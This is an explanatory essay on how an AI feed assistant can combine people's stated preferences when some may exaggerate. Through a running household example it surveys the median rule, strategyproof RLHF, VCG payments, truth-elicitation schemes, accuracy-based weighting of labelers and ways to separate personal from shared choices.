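Mara's assistant can sometimes choose what to put in the feed without deciding whether she is sincere. It can use a rule that makes exaggeration pointless, reward truthful answers, plan for several explanations of the gap between what she says she values and what she does, or limit her say over what other people see. Some of these approaches would still give less weight to an honest person who has unusual tastes or weak will.

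### Taking the median

The assistant could set the proportion of long articles in the shared feed to the median of the three reports instead of the average. If both housemates report 35%, the median is 35% whether Mara reports 50% or 80%, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

The median is *strategyproof*, meaning no one can gain by misreporting, whatever others report. Suppose Mara wants 50% and her housemates report 35% and 90%. If she tells the truth, her report is the middle one and she gets 50%. If they report 35% and 40%, the feed has 40%, and she can change it only by reporting less than 40%, which moves it further from what she wants. This result goes back to work by the economist Hervé Moulin in 1980. It assumes that each person has one favorite share and likes the feed less the further it moves from that share. Someone guarding against temptation may still ask for more than they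 want.

But a strong sincere preference has no effect on the median either. If Mara really wants 80% and her two housemates want 35%, the median leaves her 45 points from what she wants. Averaging would set the feed at 50%, which is 30 points from what she wants and 15 from what each housemate wants. The total distance is 45 points under the median and 60 under the average, so the median looks better. If the assistant squares each distance to give large misses more weight, the totals are 2,025 for the median and 1,350 for the average, so the average looks better.

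The assistant needs only the three reports to use the median. It never looks at Mara's reading history, so it cannot mistake weak will for lying. But it fails her when she is in the minority, because it ignores her.

### Strategyproof training for chatbots

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in chatbot training. In the paper's model, each labeler compares pairs of answers and values an answer by its features, giving each feature a fixed weight. The developers want the chatbot whose answers have the highest average value to the labelers.

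They proved that existing methods are not strategyproof. One of their examples has two labelers and two answers. Answer A scores ½ on each of two features, while answer B scores ¾ on the first and zero on the second. One labeler cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. If both are honest, A's total value is 1 and B's is ¾, so the model gives A. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as he likes the first. His reported value for A is then zero, so A's total drops to ½ and the model gives B. By their true preferences, he gains ¼ and the other labeler loses ½.

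The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, under one existing method, a single strategic labeler can reduce the average value from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. In their worst case, a labeler who disagrees with everyone else claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They did not measure how often real labelers do this.

Making the method strategyproof can do just as much harm. With k labelers, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best policy's value, however much data it has. That is a third with three labelers and 1% with 100. The proof treats training as an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want what everyone else hates, or the two options may be nearly worthless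 to everyone.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by narrowing the problem and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method, the pessimistic median, has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Find the median weight for each feature, considering every set of weights within those margins.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

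The most a labeler can gain by lying then shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The chosen policy also approaches the best one as labelers and comparisons increase. The shortfall is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler, leaving out some smaller factors. Because k multiplies the second term, doubling the number of labelers means that each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

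These guarantees hold only if the developers know which features matter and value is a weighted sum of them. Each labeler's comparisons must also be varied enough to cover every policy that a lie could bring about, not just the best one. Finally, the model must be able to adjust each feature independently.

A feed can easily break that last assumption because its shares must add up to 100%. Suppose three people want essays, clips and photos in the proportions 50/30/20, 30/50/20 and 20/20/60. The medians are 30, 30 and 20, which add up to only 80, so the assistant scales them up to 37.5, 37.5 and 25. If the first person instead claims to want 80/0/20, the scaled feed becomes roughly 43/29/29. Its total distance from what she wants falls from 25 points to 17, so she again benefits from lying.

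The proof also relies on the median preference approaching the average as the number of labelers grows, which is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around the average. But if two-thirds of labelers want 35% and a third want 80%, the median stays at 35% and the average at 50%, however many labelers there are. A sincere minority of any size then has as little effect as Mara does.

### Charging people for their effect on others

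Another way to remove the gain from misreporting is to charge people for the harm their reports do to others, which economists call the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) combines it with preference learning for people who may find it hard to state their own costs.

Suppose the assistant averages the reports, and each person's loss is the squared distance between the feed and what they want. Without Mara, the feed would have 35% long articles and her housemates would lose nothing. With her, she pays whatever they lose:

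| Mara's true preference | Her report | Feed | Her loss | Her payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 1,600 | 50 | 1,650 |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |

Mara does best by telling the truth in both cases, and her strong preference counts, which it does not under the median. Unlike in the penalty model, she pays nothing for the gap between her report and her reading. But the assistant has to know how much her housemates mind and convert everyone's losses into money. A rich user could then buy influence that a poor user with the same tastes could not afford.

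*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies payments for clients with different preferences who share the fine-tuning of a language model. Commercial clients already receive bills, so charging them is realistic. Charging three housemates for each change to their feed would be much harder.

### Paying for truthful answers

Researchers have also designed ways to reward truthful answers that nobody can check. The simplest is to pay people when their answers match, but this can reward them for giving the answer they expect from others. In an example from Lehmann (2024), *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture but expects others not to will earn more by writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx". Or suppose 30% of users want mostly long articles and a platform pays $1 for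 matching another randomly chosen user. Someone in that minority earns 30 cents on average by telling the truth and 70 cents by hiding it.

*Peer prediction* instead pays people according to how well their answers predict someone else's. If a reviewer likes a paper, for example, another reviewer is more likely to like it too. The designers must know beforehand how common each answer is and how much one person's answer should change the prediction of another's.

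The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Part of the reward for an answer is

log(actual share giving that answer ÷ predicted share)

If people predict on average that 20% will want mostly long articles and 30% say they do, each of the 30% scores log(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.41, and each of the other 70% scores about −0.13. People tend to treat their own view as evidence that others share it, so they expect the group to underestimate how common their view is. This gives them a reason to report it. A sincere minority can score well, but it loses points if people overestimate its size.

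Methods for eliciting comparisons often assume that people's values agree more than they do. Under the rule in *Elicit Comparison*, Alice earns 1 if she agrees with Bob and disagrees with Chad, loses 1 in the reverse case, and otherwise gets nothing. The rule works if, whenever most people prefer a to b and b to c, an even larger majority prefers a to c. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) tested this condition on sushi rankings and found that it held for 69% of the sets of three items.

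*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that pays people for ordering pairs of items the same way as someone else. They proved that truth-telling is best when everyone has a noisy impression of one underlying order, as reviewers might have of the quality of conference papers. But a preference for essays over clips is not a noisy impression of some true ranking. If only a third of users prefer essays and those users know they are in the minority, this rule pays them more for saying they prefer clips.

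Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), model annotators who choose both how much effort to make and whether to be truthful. They define three properties a good payment rule should have and propose a framework, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three. Even if they prove this, a rule that rewards agreement might underpay sincere minorities unless it compares people with others who share their tastes.

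Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and found the evidence for them sparse and weak. In one experiment on peer prediction, participants quickly coordinated on false answers that paid more, while people who received a flat fee were more truthful. Telling people that honesty pays has worked better. In another experiment, people deciding with real money gave away 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. A third group, told that truthful answers would earn the most, said 47%. But Lehmann points out that truthful answers earn the most only if other people are truthful too, so the claim may be false and people may stop trusting it.

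Strategic misreporting is a more basic problem for these methods. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) notes that models of this kind assume people care only about the payment, not about how their answers are used. A strategic reporter does care how they are used. If exaggerating would get Mara a better feed that is worth $5 to her, and telling the truth would earn her $1 more, she will still exaggerate. The methods would deter her only if the bonus for telling the truth exceeded what she gains from the feed. They would not mistake her for a liar if she were weak-willed, because they never examine her behavior.

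### Giving accurate people more weight

Influence can also serve as the reward. In the system that Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose, labelers state how likely it is that one answer is better than another. When customers later show which answer they prefer, the system updates each labeler's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

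Here α controls how much errors count. A labeler who is 70% sure has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she says 70%. If she exaggerates and says 100%, her expected error rises to 0.30, so she loses more weight. Hao and Duan proved that labelers who want to maximize their total weight do best by reporting honestly. In their model, honesty is not the best strategy when the system takes the median, because labelers want the system to pick their own answer and so converge on a common one.

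Kleine Buening and colleagues think it is more realistic to assume that labelers care about what the finished model does. Hao and Duan also tested their system only on randomly generated preferences. A later version, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), covers questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road is congested. A platform can check those answers against road sensor data, but no sensor can show what Mara values.

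If the assistant checked her answers against what she reads, it would treat weak will as inaccuracy. Suppose it takes her 80% as a forecast of how often she will choose a long article, and she does so only half the time. Her expected squared error is 0.34, compared with 0.25 if she had said 50%. With α at 0.5, her weight after ten rounds would be about 59% of what it would have been if she had said 50%. If the assistant instead checked her answers against what most users like, it would penalize her for having unusual tastes.

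Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, risk a similar mistake when they try to filter out careless chatbot users. They show each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If people prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time on average, a careful user should choose it about 70% of the time, and someone clicking at random should choose it about 50% of the time. But a careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers might also choose the stronger model only half the time, and the filter would discard their choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their requests differ, but this would help only if the groups also captured differences in taste.

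Filtering out inconsistent annotators carries a similar risk. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this, average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the people they removed may only have been still deciding what they thought.

### Keeping several explanations open

The assistant can also act while it is still unsure. Suppose it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Mara wants 80% and a one-third chance that she wants 50%. If it knew which, it would average her true preference with her housemates' 35%, giving a feed of 50% or 40%. It can compare three choices by their squared distance from the right feed:

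| Feed | Error if she wants 80% | Error if she wants 50% | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| 40% | 100 | 0 | 67 |
| 46.7% | 11 | 44 | 22 |

The compromise does best on average. The assistant accepts two-thirds of the difference between her report and her reading, so in effect it treats her report as 70%. But if a strategic Mara discovers this, she can report 95%, which the assistant will treat as 80%, and get the 50% feed she wants. The compromise therefore doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. The probabilities may also be wrong, since nobody can learn them only from what people say and do.

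Some actions make sense under several explanations of a discrepancy. For example, the assistant could put one long article at the top of Mara's own feed and leave the clips a tap away. If she is weak-willed, this makes the article easier to choose. If she is trying to acquire a taste for long articles, it gives her practice. If she is content with clips, she loses only a moment, and the assistant can easily undo the change.

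A learner can also ask the person about the discrepancy. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) develops a way to decide whom to ask when people's choices conflict with the reasons they give. For example, someone might choose a policy associated with protecting nature but mention only its cost. The study used a survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among energy policies for a Dutch municipality, and 876 of them explained at least one choice in writing.

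Liscio and colleagues list several causes of such conflicts, none of which involves lying. The software may have misread the explanation, the person may connect the policy with different values than the researchers do, or the person may fail to act on their values. When a conflict arises, their method prioritizes the stated reasons and treats the researchers' assumption about what the policy stands for as wrong for that person.

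Two human judges then ranked participants' values after reading their choices and explanations. On the comparisons where the judges agreed, the method that combined choices and reasons matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. But the choice-only method was seriously handicapped because the researchers' initial assumptions made it rank cost-effectiveness first, or tied for first, for everyone. The judges also agreed on only 45% of the comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

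Liscio and colleagues proposed first asking the people whose explanations conflict most with their choices. They simulated this by revealing how annotators had already labeled those people's explanations, and found no clear advantage over choosing people at random. Their method tended to select people who had written little, since a short explanation reveals few values and so is likely to differ from what the choices suggest. A large gap may therefore be a poor guide to whom a learner should ask.

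The wording and consequences of the question also matter. If the assistant asks, "Do you really want 80%?", a strategic Mara will say yes. It might learn more by asking whether she would like fewer clips on her own phone and promising not to use the answer to divide the shared feed. If she is weak-willed, she has a reason to say yes, and if she is content with clips, she has little reason to lie. But the assistant can rely on the answer only for helping her with her own feed. If it also uses the answer to decide how far to believe her 80%, she can gain by saying yes whether or not she wants fewer clips.

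### Giving people more say over what affects only them

Procaccia (2026) argues that alignment becomes a problem of social choice when an AI system's decisions affect more than one person, because someone has to reconcile their preferences. Mara's own phone affects only her, so the assistant could follow her request for 80% there, where she has little to gain by exaggerating. On the screen she shares, it could use the median or an average.

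The assistant could also use a single report for both screens. Suppose Mara wants 50% on both, cares about them equally, and measures her loss by squared distance. Her phone follows her report exactly, while the shared feed averages all three housemates' reports. Reporting 80% would get her the shared feed she wants but set her phone 30 points too high. Her best report is 53%, so she now exaggerates by 3 points instead of 30. If she sincerely wants 80%, her best report is 89%, which still overstates what she wants but is no longer 100%. The assistant doesn't look at what she reads, so it doesn't penalize her for weak will. The approach fails if she wants different things on the two screens, for example if she likes discussing long articles with her housemates but prefers clips when she is alone.

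People also have preferences about what others see. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, discusses these "nosy preferences" in content moderation. Under this approach, if Mara wants her housemates to read more serious news on their own phones, the assistant should give that wish little or no weight, even if it is sincere.

Ignoring nosy preferences has a drawback, which the economist Amartya Sen identified in 1970. Suppose a gossip column can go to Mara, to her housemate Tom or to nobody. Tom wants nobody to get it, but would rather read it himself than have Mara read it. Mara most wants Tom to get it, because she thinks he is too serious, but would rather read it herself than have it go to nobody. If each controls their own feed, Tom refuses the column and Mara accepts it, even though both would have preferred Tom to get it. A learner that protects people's control over their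 own feeds has to accept some outcomes like this.

A learner also has to determine who is affected by a user's reports. A platform could estimate this by changing one user's report in a copy of its system and measuring how much other people's feeds change. It could then let Mara's likes shape her own feed but give them less weight in other people's. That would limit the damage from exaggeration, but it would also weaken campaigns like the one for little-known authors, which helped readers whose tastes the system had missed.

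Sometimes the platform can turn a shared decision into separate ones. A college admissions assistant doesn't need a single policy for everyone on mentioning grants if it can tell each student about the aid they ask for. Students who need grants then don't have to outvote the others or misreport their views on campus trivia. Three people watching the same television can't divide the decision this way, though they could take turns choosing.
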